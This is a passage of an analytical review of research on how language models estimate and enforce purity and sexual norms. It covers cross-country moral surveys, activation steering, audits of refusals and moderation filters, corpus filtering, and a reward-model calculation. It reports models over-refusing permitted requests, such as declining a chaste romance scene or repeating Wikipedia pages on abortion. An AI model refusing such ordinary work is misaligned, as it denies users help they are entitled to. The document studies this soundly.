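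Compression toward the average would explain part of the pattern. If a model gave all 19 countries in the 2021 data a purity score of 3.2, roughly their average, its score would be 0.7 too high for Ireland and 1.0 too low for Egypt. But it would overestimate about as many countries as it underestimated, so a model that scores most countries too low must also be underestimating purity in general.

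These results are compatible with EvalMORAAL, where GPT-4o's country estimates reached a correlation of 0.89 on the World Values Survey. The two studies used different questions, and correlation doesn't measure whether a model's estimates are consistently too low. GPT-4o could rank acts and countries fairly well while placing most of them too close to the liberal end.

#### Checks on the result

Zewail and colleagues tested whether the models did badly because the questions were in English. They collected answers from another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. This agrees with the finding that GPT-4o-mini's judgements about sex followed Western norms whatever language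 it answered in, although that study measured the model's stated judgements rather than its estimates for different countries.

The team also tested Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro, and repeated the exercise with Morality-as-Cooperation, another theory, which divides morality into seven ways of cooperating, such as helping family and returning favours. With data from 63 countries in 29 languages, the models again made large errors about non-Western populations. The problem therefore doesn't depend on the MFQ-2. However, purity isn't one of the seven categories, so this second test can't confirm the error on purity.

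Differences in how people use rating scales are harder to rule out. If Egyptians rate nearly every virtue highly, a model that predicts more moderate ratings will appear to underestimate their overall moral concern. Comparing each scale with the country's own average would help separate rating habits from actual moral concern. These habits could explain much of the error in overall moral concern, but they explain the error in purity less well, because the models' purity predictions were too low in most countries, not only in those where people give high ratings.

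The researchers recruited the human sample online, so it may overrepresent educated people with international connections. In Pew's surveys, less educated adults were stricter about nearly everything. If they also care more about purity, the real averages are higher than the recorded ones, and the models underestimate them by more than it appears.

The study came out in 2026 but tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Newer models may better predict how much purity matters to people. But their training data may include the questionnaire and the published national averages, which would make a good score weaker evidence of understanding.

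### When models answer for themselves

Models can also rate the statements as they apply to themselves. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) tested four models this way, running the MFQ-2 100 times in each of eight languages. The table gives the average purity scores for the two language groups Aksoy compared.

| Model | English, French, Spanish and Russian | Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese |
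|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.47 | 3.21 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.37 | 3.06 |
| Mistral NeMo, 12 billion parameters | 2.84 | 2.60 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 2.79 | 2.60 |

Aksoy calls the first group WEIRD languages and the second non-WEIRD. All four models put more weight on purity in the WEIRD group, whereas people in less WEIRD societies are the ones who care more about it. (The sign of the test statistic for GPT-4o-mini contradicts its averages, so one of them is misprinted, but the text of the paper supports the averages.)

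The grouping is too crude to support much more than that. Arabic and Japanese are in the same group, though in the 2021 data the average purity score was 3.97 across the three Arabic-speaking samples and 2.63 in Japan. English is in the WEIRD group, but the people who answered in English included Nigerians (3.80) as well as the Irish (2.51). Even if a model matched the speakers of every language perfectly, its group averages could still be hard to interpret.

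Aksoy also compared the models with 100 human respondents in each of six languages. GPT-3.5-Turbo came closest on purity, but all four models differed from people by more than chance would explain. The models' answers were most stable and closest to human answers in English, and less similar to them in Arabic and Japanese. Aksoy takes the variation between languages as a sign that models adapt to each language's culture. The purity scores are poor evidence for this, since a model that had adapted to Arabic speakers should have become stricter in Arabic.

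The prompt may also have affected the scores. Aksoy instructed the models to choose an option without explanation, never to use words such as "cannot" or "unfortunately", and not to write negative sentences about the statement. A model following the last rule might avoid "does not describe me at all", which would raise all its scores. Machine translation of the instructions could have made this effect stronger in some languages.

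An older study, *AI Psychometrics*, gave several models the original version of the questionnaire and found that they put more emphasis on purity, authority and loyalty than politically moderate Americans did. Psychologists associate this pattern with conservatives. A model can rate purity highly in its own answers and still guess too low for Egyptians, so this result need not contradict the finding that models underestimate purity. The original questionnaire also had different purity statements, including one against doing disgusting things even when nobody is harmed, and a model could agree with that one without endorsing statements about virginity.

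Models' own purity scores vary with the model, the language and the version of the questionnaire, and may predict their behavior poorly. It is better established that models underestimate how much purity matters to people when predicting a country's answers, because this appeared with several companies' models and in several languages.

### Looking for purity inside a model

Models could underestimate how much purity matters to people because they lack a clear internal representation of it. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, tested whether models have one by examining their activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it reads. They studied 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, which had only been pretrained, and the other seven were versions of the same models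 that the developers had trained further to follow instructions.

The researchers took an existing collection of short moral scenarios and used GPT-5-mini to expand it to about 200 for each of five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which is their name for purity. A sixth set described breaches of mere social convention, such as bad manners. Human experts reviewed the generated scenarios. The researchers then recorded each model's activations at the last word of every scenario and calculated a direction for sanctity:

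v = (average activation for sanctity scenarios) − (average activation for comparison scenarios)

They scaled v to a length of 1 and tested it on Reddit posts that people had already labelled by foundation. They gave each post a score s = v · h, where h is the model's activation for that post. The score is high when h points the same way as v. If the model represents sanctity as something distinct, posts about sanctity should score higher than other posts.

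Sanctity was the most isolated of the five foundations in 12 of the 14 models. In the instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the distance from authority was 0.82 for sanctity and 0.07 for loyalty, in units of the typical spread of scores within a group of posts. These 12 models' arrangement differs from that of Moral Foundations Theory, which traditionally groups sanctity with loyalty and authority. The two exceptions were versions of Qwen3-30B, one of which placed sanctity fairly close to care.

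The other four foundations have separate directions too. In all seven base models, Yu and colleagues could distinguish each of the five foundations from social convention. Sanctity was unusual for its distance from the other four. Finding all five in base models also suggests that models learn them in pretraining, before any rater has ranked an answer. Later training strengthened the sanctity direction in the small Mistral model and weakened it in the smallest Qwen model.

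The separation is modest. In Qwen2.5-7B, the base model with the clearest directions, a post about one of the foundations outscored a neutral post only about 66 per cent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50. These directions are statistical tendencies and don't show that the model stores purity in one place.

The researchers changed models' answers to the MFQ-2 by adding a foundation's direction to their activations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose or fell almost linearly with the amount they added. An engineer could use this method to make a model endorse chastity more strongly, whatever its original reasons for endorsing it.

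These results don't show whether a model knows how much purity matters to Moroccans. A person can recognise that a story is about purity without knowing how a Moroccan would react to it. The method also has trouble separating a moral concern from its usual subject matter. Posts about sanctity probably mention bodies, sex and dirt more often than posts about authority do, so the direction could partly track those topics. The researchers checked that the scenarios were similar in length and emotional tone, but their topics could still differ.

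The researchers used a second tool to break activations into thousands of simpler components, and looked at which web pages triggered each one. In the smaller Llama base model, they found two rare sanctity components that responded to text about the religious and moral education of Christian children. This hints at whose purity norms the model learned, though two components in one model are thin evidence. A model that learned about purity mainly from Christian writing in English might well misjudge how much purity matters in Egypt.

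### Is purity one thing?

Some psychologists, including Kurt Gray, doubt that purity is a single concern for a model to understand. Gray, who wrote *Problem of Purity* (2022) with colleagues, has long argued that all moral judgement is about harm. On his view, people who condemn a private sexual act think it does harm, perhaps to the couple's souls or their future children, even if a psychologist has labelled the act harmless. Their apparent concern with purity would then be a concern with harm that other people fail to see.

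*Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?* adds experimental evidence against the idea that purity is a distinct moral domain. Participants typically judged purity violations to be only slightly immoral or not immoral at all, except when the violations affected health. They also rated violations of other people's autonomy as more disgusting, and more tainting to the soul, than purity violations. This result fits poorly with the theory that disgust and spiritual taint are the marks of purity violations.

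In defence of purity, Atari and colleagues reply that WEIRD researchers developed the theories that reduce morality to one principle, using WEIRD participants. They argue that preferring simple theories is no reason to expect people to have only one kind of moral concern. They can also point out that, in a mostly American sample, purity scores correlated with religiosity at 0.72, while care scores correlated with it at 0.01. If the purity scale just measured compassion, the two correlations should be closer.

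That reply works against a crude version of Gray's theory, but Gray could answer that believers see harms that a compassion scale doesn't measure. The internal evidence from models can't settle the question either. Yu and colleagues say their findings support theories with several moral concerns, but warn against reading the results as a direct test of Moral Foundations Theory in people. Sanctity could form its own direction in a model simply because people use distinctive words when they write about it.

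The critics seem to be right that the scale mixes several things. In the same sample, purity scores correlated at 0.40 with sensitivity to disgust and at 0.72 with valuing cleanliness, devotion and self-discipline. They correlated at 0.73 with right-wing authoritarianism, slightly higher than the authority scale did (0.69). A devout person, a squeamish person and a strict disciplinarian could all score highly for different reasons. Many societies praise chastity together with piety and temperance, so these concerns often occur together, but not always.

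A purity score is an imperfect proxy for sexual norms because it also counts views on swearing, medicine and the sacred body. Suppose a Catholic mechanic gives 5 to the three statements about sex and 1 to the three about these other topics. His average is 3. A yoga teacher who sees no value in chastity, but hates swearing, distrusts synthetic drugs and thinks of her body as a temple, gives the opposite ratings and also scores 3. The two would give an unmarried couple very different advice about sharing a room.

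The finding that models underestimate how much purity matters to other people is ambiguous in the same way. A low estimate for Morocco could mean that a model underrates the importance of virginity there, or that it misjudges Moroccan attitudes to natural medicine. The first seems more likely, because GPT-3 also overestimated how acceptable people outside the rich West find casual sex. Researchers could check by reporting the three sexual statements separately. Even those cover only part of sexual morality, since none mentions homosexuality, pornography or what a wife owes her husband.

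## Do models treat sex more strictly than violence?

A novelist might ask a model for one scene in which a detective finds a mutilated body and another in which he goes to bed with his wife. The model's questionnaire answers about chastity don't reliably predict which scene it will write, so researchers have to test it with actual requests. The cleanest experiment would pair sexual requests with violent ones that readers had rated as equally strong. Most of the tests described here cover only one of the two subjects, or test a moderation filter instead of the model, so comparing their results takes some care.

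A 2024 test of ChatGPT-4o found the model stricter with nudity and sex than with violence and drugs, and stricter with female subjects than with male ones. OpenAI has since replaced that model, so the result doesn't describe its current ones, but it is consistent with the old complaint that American culture objects more to nudity than to violence.

### Flat refusals

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues gathered much more evidence on refusals for *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a paper presented at a security conference in February 2026. They sent provocative statements and questions to 15 models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, and collected more than 700,000 replies in 13 languages. Three language models voted on whether each reply was a flat refusal. Other classifiers flagged "soft moderation", meaning replies that dodge the question, bury the answer under disclaimers or lecture the user.

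The models flatly refused 21.8 per cent of sexual prompts, the highest rate of any category, compared with 8.5 per cent of hate speech prompts. The order changes when soft moderation, such as objecting, giving a warning or changing the subject, is also counted. The models refused or softened their replies to 42.5 per cent of sexual prompts, 52.8 per cent of hate speech prompts and 70.0 per cent of a miscellaneous set, which contained questions such as how to build a bomb or bully someone into suicide. Since sexual prompts had the highest rate of flat refusals, most of the moderation in the miscellaneous set must have been soft.

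This is some evidence that models are especially strict about sex, but the categories are untidy. The study had no separate category for violence, and its sexual set included a question about where in Cuba to find the best prostitutes, which a model could refuse because of the law or the risk of exploitation. The soft-moderation figures also depend heavily on which classifier is used. Lipphardt and colleagues trained their own, which labelled 54 per cent of replies as softly moderated, while Gemini and a GPT model labelled about 16 per cent that way. Their classifier counted a reply as moderated if it disagreed with the claim that gay people are a burden to society, though many readers would consider that an answer. The three judges of flat refusals differed by less than three percentage points on average, so those figures are more reliable.

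The models also differed from each other. On the German set of sexual prompts, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused or softened its answer 54.4 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 6.9 per cent of the time. The set had only five prompts, repeated across languages and locations, so the exact gap means little. Still, Lai's role-play study found a similar spread among other models.

Lai's twenty requests are hard to interpret because they cast the model as the user's girlfriend, Amy. The first of the four levels involves a sunset, the second asks Amy to whisper something to keep the user thinking about her, the third asks for undressing and touch, and the fourth asks for a graphic sex act. Lai interprets the replies as four different policies, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's blanket ban to DeepSeek-V3's inconsistency. On one third-level request, Claude scored 0, GPT-4o and DeepSeek each scored 1, and Gemini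 scored 3.

Claude may have refused the sunset scene out of prudishness, or because it was asked to play someone's girlfriend. Its standard reply identified it as an AI assistant, which fits the second explanation. A researcher could test this by asking for the same scene between two characters in a novel. The evidence on DeepSeek is unclear because the paper cites the same reply as a categorical refusal in one passage and as a sensual scene in another. Lai sent no violent requests, so the study can't show whether any of the four models was stricter about sex than about violence.

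### What the filters flag

Moderation filters give nearly the opposite impression. Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, tested the filter that OpenAI used for ChatGPT on popular American television. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from synopses of 1,392 episodes, which made up the first seasons of 100 shows. They then ran the filter on those scripts and on 81 real ones.

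The filter flagged 69 per cent of the real scripts, 19 per cent of GPT-3.5's and 17 per cent of GPT-4's, and violence was by far the most common reason. *Daredevil*, *Gotham* and *Game of Thrones* were among the shows with the most flagged scripts. The filter even flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG, which is meant for family viewing with some parental guidance.

Two later audits had similar results. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, ran a newer version of the same filter on 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues. Violence accounted for 81.5 per cent of the content it flagged. One flagged page described the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. The filter even classed a page about sexual misconduct allegations against the musician Sean Combs as violent.

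Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five filters, including OpenAI's, Google's and one that Anthropic builds by giving Claude a moderation prompt. For each filter, they read 50 harmless texts that it had wrongly flagged or scored highly, mostly summaries of films and television episodes suitable for teenagers. Of these 250 texts, 126 contained violence and 58 contained sexual material (some contained both).

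### Why both findings can be true

A filter can flag violence more often than sex without being stricter about it, because popular television contains much more violence than explicit sex. Suppose that 60 of 100 scripts have a violent scene and 10 have an explicit sex scene, and that a filter flags 40 per cent of the violent scripts and 80 per cent of the sexual ones. It will raise 24 flags for violence and 8 for sex, so three quarters of its flags are for violence although it is twice as strict about sex. To measure strictness, researchers would have to report the share of sexual scenes and the share of violent scenes that the filter flagged, ideally for scenes with the same age rating.

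The thresholds in OpenAI's filter are weak evidence that it treats sex more strictly than violence. The filter scores each text from 0 to 1 in several categories and flags it if a score is above the threshold for that category. Mahomed and colleagues worked out that the threshold was about 0.62 for violence and 0.53 for sex. The filter therefore flagged sex at a slightly lower score, but the same score may not mean the same thing in both categories.

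The other reason is that the filter checks only what the model has written, so it has nothing sexual to flag if the model leaves out the sex. Mahomed and colleagues found signs of this. Real scripts scored high for both sexual content and violence, while generated scripts scored relatively low for sexual content. Generated romances had some of the lowest scores of any genre, which is surprising because romances often involve sex. Some of GPT-4's scripts were just apologies for not being able to write explicit material.

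Length complicates this comparison. Real scripts averaged about 11,700 words, while even the best prompt produced only about 580. A script that short omits most of the episode, so it would have fewer flagged passages even if the model avoided nothing. But length alone doesn't explain why violence still dominated the generated scripts while sex became less common. Most likely, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 avoided sex as they wrote but included violence more freely, and the filter then caught some of that violence. This would be consistent with the ChatGPT-4o result.

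A user of the finished product would notice both layers. The novelist's bedroom scene might never appear, or might stop at a kiss. The murder scene might appear in full and then be hidden behind a warning, as flagged text was in the version of ChatGPT that Mahomed and colleagues examined in 2023.

Researchers can test DeepSeek-V3 separately from the company's service because anyone can download the model. Lipphardt and colleagues found soft moderation in 26.8 per cent of replies from the service and 23.2 per cent of replies from a copy run on their own computers. Flat refusals made up 3.5 and 4.0 per cent respectively. Most of DeepSeek's caution therefore seems to come from the model itself. These figures cover all subjects, and the balance between model and service could be different for sex.

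### Warnings instead of refusals

Discussing a book that contains an erotic scene is a different task from writing one. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models 17 questions about each of 400 books in February 2026, collecting 40,800 replies. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-4.1-Fast and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus. Half of the books, including *Lolita*, *Gender Queer* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, came from the American Library Association's records of formal complaints asking a school or library to remove or restrict a title. The other half had no such complaint on record.

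Only 30 of those replies were refusals. The models added warnings instead, such as a note that a book has mature content. The table shows how often the replies contained a warning or mentioned a theme, averaged over the six models.

| Content of the reply | Books with complaints (%) | Other books (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A warning | 44.6 | 33.3 |
| Sexual content | 87.5 | 44.5 |
| LGBTQ themes | 24.6 | 1.0 |
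| Race or racism | 30.4 | 14.0 |
| Violence | 76.0 | 86.0 |

The models gave more warnings about the books with complaints, even though they mentioned violence less often when discussing them, so violence can't explain the extra warnings. Sex is the obvious candidate, but the two groups of books also differ in LGBTQ themes, race and notoriety. A model may also have learned from news reports in its training data to introduce a banned book with care. To isolate the effect of sex, the researchers would have to compare warnings for sexual and non-sexual books within the same group.

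Yu and colleagues argue that the models exaggerate the link between complaints and sex. They estimate that about 65 per cent of the books with complaints contain sexual content, while the models mentioned it in 87.5 per cent of replies about those books. For the other books, they estimate only about 5 per cent, but the models mentioned sexual content in 44.5 per cent of replies. The gap between the two groups is therefore smaller in the replies (43 points) than in the books (60 points). The models seem to bring up sex too often whether or not a book has drawn complaints.

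Part of this may be an artefact of the scoring. The researchers detected themes by searching for keywords, so a reply telling a parent that *Jane Eyre* has no sexual content could count as mentioning it. The count of warnings has a similar flaw, because the researchers counted words such as "explicit" as warnings. The largest gap, 19 points, came from a request for a library note on why a book had been challenged. An accurate note would often have to use such words if the book had been challenged, but would have no reason to if it hadn't.

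The complaints are American, but the gap in warnings was similar for Chinese and Western models. It was 9.4 points for Qwen-Plus and 11.4 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 8.4 for Claude and 15.3 for Gemini. A Chinese model may therefore give a reader in Shanghai more warnings about the books that worry parents in American school districts. This doesn't prove that the model has learned those parents' norms, because the same books might worry Chinese parents too.

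### Gay and straight, women and men

Someone who condemns homosexuality on grounds of purity would object more to a gay couple than to a straight couple doing the same thing. Proebsting and colleagues tested something close to this in filters. They measured how often each filter wrongly flagged harmless text about a group, and divided by how often it wrongly flagged harmless text in general:

suppression = (share of harmless text about the group that the filter flags) / (share of all harmless text that the filter flags)

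A value of 1 means the group fares no worse than average. For filters that return only a score, the researchers compared typical scores in the same way.

One dataset puts different identity words into the same short phrases, such as "hug gay", so the surrounding text can't explain a difference. OpenAI's filter had a suppression score of 3.59 for LGBT phrases, 1.83 for phrases about straight people and 0 for most other groups. Perspective, a filter from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored 3.6 for LGBT phrases and 2.28 for straight ones. Claude scored 0.70 and 0.63, so it was lenient towards both. All five filters treated the LGBT phrases worse, but OpenAI's underlying scores reversed the order, at 2.26 for LGBT phrases and 2.55 for straight ones.

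With summaries of films and television episodes, no consistent difference between gay and straight content remained, and the filters tended to treat both as sexual. A filter could produce this pattern without any norm against homosexuality if it learned from online comments that the word "gay" often appears in abuse or pornography and "straight" somewhat less often. The effect on a gay teenager whose harmless question is blocked is the same whether or not the filter has such a norm.

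The ChatGPT-4o test also reported stricter handling of female subjects, but the evidence from the filters is mixed. In the three filters that return a yes-or-no flag, harmless text about women had about twice the odds of being wrongly flagged as similar text that was not about women. For text about men, the odds were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high. Most of that text came from online comments. In the film and television summaries, men were the worst-affected group for both OpenAI's filter and Claude, perhaps because films about men have more fights. Mahomed and colleagues found that episodes tagged with female nudity scored higher for sexual content than those tagged with male nudity, but they had too few such episodes to be sure.

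### Do refusals follow local norms?

Lipphardt and colleagues found that refusal rates did not rise with the strictness of the society where a language is spoken, as they should if models had absorbed the norms of each language's speakers. German prompts had the highest rate of flat refusals, at 13.3 per cent, about twice the rate for English. Zulu had the most soft moderation and the highest combined rate of refusal and soft moderation, at 33.8 per cent, among 13 languages that included Arabic, Persian and Turkish. Portuguese had the lowest combined rate, at 22.4 per cent.

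The researchers suggest that models have seen little Zulu and respond cautiously when they are uncertain, and that a model which splits long Zulu words into fragments may mistake some fragments for forbidden words. Both explanations are guesses, but they seem more plausible than the models having learned a Zulu sexual norm from very little text. These rates pool all five categories, so they could still hide a link between language and strictness about sex in particular.

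Requests sent from Russia had the highest rate of moderation, 33.0 per cent against an average of 29.8, but this may reflect which companies serve Russia and have little to do with how any model treats Russians. OpenAI's and Google's models were not available there, which excluded GPT-4.1, the model with the lowest overall rate at 20.6 per cent. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest overall rate at 38.4 per cent, was available, as were Grok and DeepSeek.

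### Rival explanations for the strictness

The refusals suggest that models are stricter about sex than about comparable violence. If so, the cause could be a purity norm, or a company's worries about the law, its reputation or children. Lai's study suggests it could also be a reluctance to act as a user's romantic partner, since some experts worry that people become dependent on such companions. Models would behave differently depending on which explanation is right.

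| Explanation | Chaste romance | Graphic sex | Clinical advice | Signs that a child is involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity norm | Cautious | Refuses | Cautious | Cautious with or without them |
| Legal or reputational caution | Writes it | Refuses | Answers, except where the law is a threat | Somewhat stricter |
| Fear of under-age users | Writes it | Refuses unless the user is clearly an adult | Answers | Much stricter |
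| Reluctance to play a partner | Refuses in role-play, writes it in a story | Refuses in role-play | Answers | Little change |

#### Romance and explicit scenes

A purity norm explains the romance results poorly. Three of Lai's four models wrote the sunset scene, and Gemini called the user "babe". Claude refused, but a reluctance to play a partner explains that at least as well as a purity norm does. The six models that discussed *Lolita* and *Fifty Shades of Grey* almost never refused, which would be unexpected if they treated the subject as degrading, though their warnings could still reflect a milder purity norm.

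Legal or reputational caution explains the refusals better, particularly for Gemini, which wrote suggestive scenes and then refused all five graphic requests. It is a weaker explanation for GPT-4o, which declined a request for a whispered tease that no law forbids. A company might still fear headlines about flirtatious chatbots, but reputational caution that broad could explain almost any refusal. Testing it would require predicting in advance which requests would embarrass the company.

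#### Clinical advice

There is less evidence on clinical advice. Lai also sent eight requests for information, on subjects such as safe sex and consent, but the published findings concern the role-play. The closest substitute is a study by Dai and colleagues, who asked models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia pages. Refusals were rare overall, with GPT-5 refusing 1.2 per cent of pages and GPT-4.1 refusing 3.9 per cent. Most of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the page.

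In the first week of September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", for reasons such as "detailed medical instructions or dosages". These were a fifth of the pages in that category, and it had refused none before. GPT-4.1 soon became stricter too. When the researchers requested the page "Abortion" 100 times, it refused 88 times and evaded the request the other 12. It answered every request for a control page, "Skilled worker".

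Legal caution fits these refusals better than a purity norm does, although a purity norm would also predict caution about clinical information. A norm absorbed from training text would be unlikely to appear within two weeks. GPT-4.1 also refused the page "Anti-abortion movements" in 75 of 100 attempts, and somebody who objected to abortion would have no reason to suppress a page about its opponents. In the same week, Texas legislators passed a bill that lets private citizens sue anyone who distributes abortion pills. OpenAI announced no change of policy, so the timing may be a coincidence.

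Asking a model to repeat an encyclopedia page is also an odd request, and a model that refuses might still give a full answer to a woman who asks how long she will bleed after taking the pills.

#### Signs of a child

The books study offers some support for the idea that models are stricter about sex because the user may be under age. The gap in warnings between books with and without complaints was 13.5 points when a parent asked whether a 14-year-old should read the book, 14.5 when the question was about an under-age reader, and only 2.7 when the request was for a plot summary. But a sensible librarian would also say more about sex to the parent of a 14-year-old than to an adult who wants the plot. These prompts test how a model gives advice about children, not how it treats a user who may be a child. To test how the user's apparent age matters, a researcher could send the same request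 for a love scene with a hint that the user is an adult, such as a mention of her divorce, or a child, such as a mention of her homework.

OpenAI's filter did not follow the usual standards for teenagers either. Mahomed and colleagues note that the company accepted users from age 13, yet its filter flagged 71 per cent of the real scripts rated TV-14, meaning suitable from age 14 in the American system. Most of those flags were probably for violence. A company concerned mainly with protecting children could have set the filter closer to the ratings American parents use.

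Legal and reputational caution therefore explains the most, and a purity norm the least, at least for what these models did when asked. Fear of under-age users is a plausible explanation but has been poorly tested. The explanations also overlap more than they appear to in the table, because a company that fears complaints will tend to adopt the norms of whoever complains. If parents who care about purity complain more than novelists who want sex scenes, the parents' norm can shape a model's behavior even if no engineer shares it and the model didn't learn it from text.

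### Does any public share the pattern?

No country's people are an obvious match for where these models draw the line. The violence flags resemble the priorities of Scandinavian film boards, while the reluctance to write sex scenes is closer to those of American or East Asian boards. Japan, where opinion on pornography and film ratings also diverge, is perhaps the best match for a model that calls pornography a private matter but won't write it. The comparison is limited, though, because film boards make rules for cinemas, and no Japanese board would object to a couple watching a sunset.

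The models also differ so much from each other that there is no single line to match. If two people had sent the same mild request from Lai's set to different chatbots, one could have concluded that chatbots were prudish and the other that they were shameless.

A better comparison would need a survey in which people in several countries read sexual and violent requests and say which ones a program should fulfil for an adult. Researchers could then compare a model's refusals with each country's answers to the same requests, without having to treat a refusal as a moral opinion.

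## How do training text and human raters pass on sexual norms?

Most of a model's training text comes from the web, where many pages are pornographic, so developers usually remove much of the sexual content before pretraining. The text they keep, and the choices of the raters who later compare the model's answers, influence what the model says about sex and what it refuses.

### Cleaning the web

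One crude way to remove sexual pages from training text is to discard every page that contains a forbidden word. Google researchers did this when they built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from an April 2019 copy of the web archive Common Crawl. Their list included "sex", "porn" and various slurs. Its original purpose was to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined what the list had removed. It cut about 30 million of 395 million pages (8 per cent), which held about a fifth of the text. The removed pages were more than three times as long as the others on average, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31 per cent belonged to clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

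C4's blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnic group. The researchers read a small sample of the removed pages and found that 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were the kind the list was meant to catch, but the list also removed ordinary writing about gay couples from the data used to train models. It also removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English, compared with 6 per cent of pages in the English typical of white Americans.

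Filtering training text with a word list can also change the mix of moral views that remains. The filter keeps a sermon against fornication if it avoids the listed words, but removes a clinic's page about safe sex that uses them.

#### Later filters

Builders of later open corpora often filtered pages by web address first. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, combined with a score for suspicious words in the address. This method can spare the clinic's page, but it removes every page on a blocked site. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) used a list of about 3.7 million adult addresses from a collection that schools typically use to control internet access.

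*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) drew on the same collection and also blocked sites where too many pages contained the names of dating sites or certain banned expressions. The researchers accepted that this would exclude many harmless sites because they wanted to make models less likely to behave harmfully. A standard for what schoolchildren may see has therefore helped shape the training text of models for adults. It could make a model more cautious about sex even if nobody at the company that built the model was thinking about under-age users.

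Filters in commercial models are harder to study. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports on English-language models and found that descriptions of filtering had become vaguer over time, though a few open projects, such as the Dolma corpus used for the OLMo models, published their methods. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering harmful text out of the pretraining data in the reports on Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. OpenAI, however, reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it used classifiers and a word list to reduce the amount of inappropriate erotic text in GPT-4's pretraining data.

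Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on web pages from August 2024 and counted the mentions of real people each removed. C4's word list removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men, perhaps because people write about women's bodies and sex lives more often. Filters for "quality" removed far more text and affected men more. One, which favoured pages like those Reddit users had recommended, removed 45 per cent of mentions of Western men and 33 per cent of mentions of Western women. Reddit users' tastes might therefore influence a model's sexual norms more than a list of rude words does.

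Filtering only partly explains why some societies' norms are scarce in the text. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51 per cent of C4's pages were on servers in the United States. Nigeria, with tens of millions of English speakers, hosted 0.03 per cent as many pages as the United States. These figures exaggerate the gap, because a Nigerian blog may sit on an American server, but the gap is probably real.

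Neither audit compared a model trained with the removed pages to one trained without them, so we don't know how much the filters changed any model's answers about sex. The closest evidence is an experiment cited by Stranisci and Hardmeier, in which removing toxic text from the training data made models worse at recognising toxicity. A model trained on little sexual text might similarly be worse at distinguishing sex education from erotica, and might refuse requests for either.

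### From rankings to refusals

In the classic method of training on preference data, developers use the raters' choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores each reply. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring replies.

To turn choices into scores, they normally use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards for two replies, the probability that a rater prefers a to b is:

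P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(a) − r(b)])

Only the gap between the rewards matters. If raters prefer a in a share p of comparisons, the gap that fits their choices best is:

r(a) − r(b) = log[p / (1 − p)]

Suppose a novelist asks for an explicit love scene, and two groups of raters compare a reply containing the scene with a refusal. Group A prefers the refusal in 80 per cent of comparisons and group B in 20 per cent. If group A supplies 70 per cent of the ratings, the refusal wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 per cent of the comparisons. The reward gap between the two replies is log(0.62/0.38), or 0.49.

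Developers don't let the language model chase the reward without limit, because it could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so training maximises:

average reward − β × KL(new model‖starting model)

Here the KL divergence measures how far the new model's replies have moved from the old one's, and β sets the weight of the penalty. When there are only two possible replies, the best solution has a simple form:

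new odds of refusing = old odds of refusing × e^(reward gap / β)

If the starting model refuses half the time, its odds of refusing are 1 to 1. With β = 0.1, the new odds are e^4.9, or about 134 to 1, so the trained model refuses about 99 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for other pools and a heavier penalty, with the same starting odds.

| Group A's share of the pool | Comparisons the refusal wins | Reward gap | Refusals, β = 0.1 | Refusals, β = 1 |
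|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38% | −0.49 | 1% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 53% | 0.12 | 77% | 53% |
| 70% | 62% | 0.49 | 99% | 62% |

With β = 1, this model would refuse as often as the raters preferred a refusal. The lighter penalty amplifies their modest preference for refusal, so novelists would get their scene less than one time in a hundred, although 38 per cent of the raters' choices favoured writing it. A small change in recruitment can also have a large effect. Raising group A's share of the pool from 50 to 55 per cent raises refusals from 50 to 77 per cent.

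Balancing the pool of raters doesn't guarantee a balanced model. An evenly split pool produces no reward gap, so this stage of training doesn't change the model. If earlier training had made it refuse 90 per cent of the time, it would still do so.

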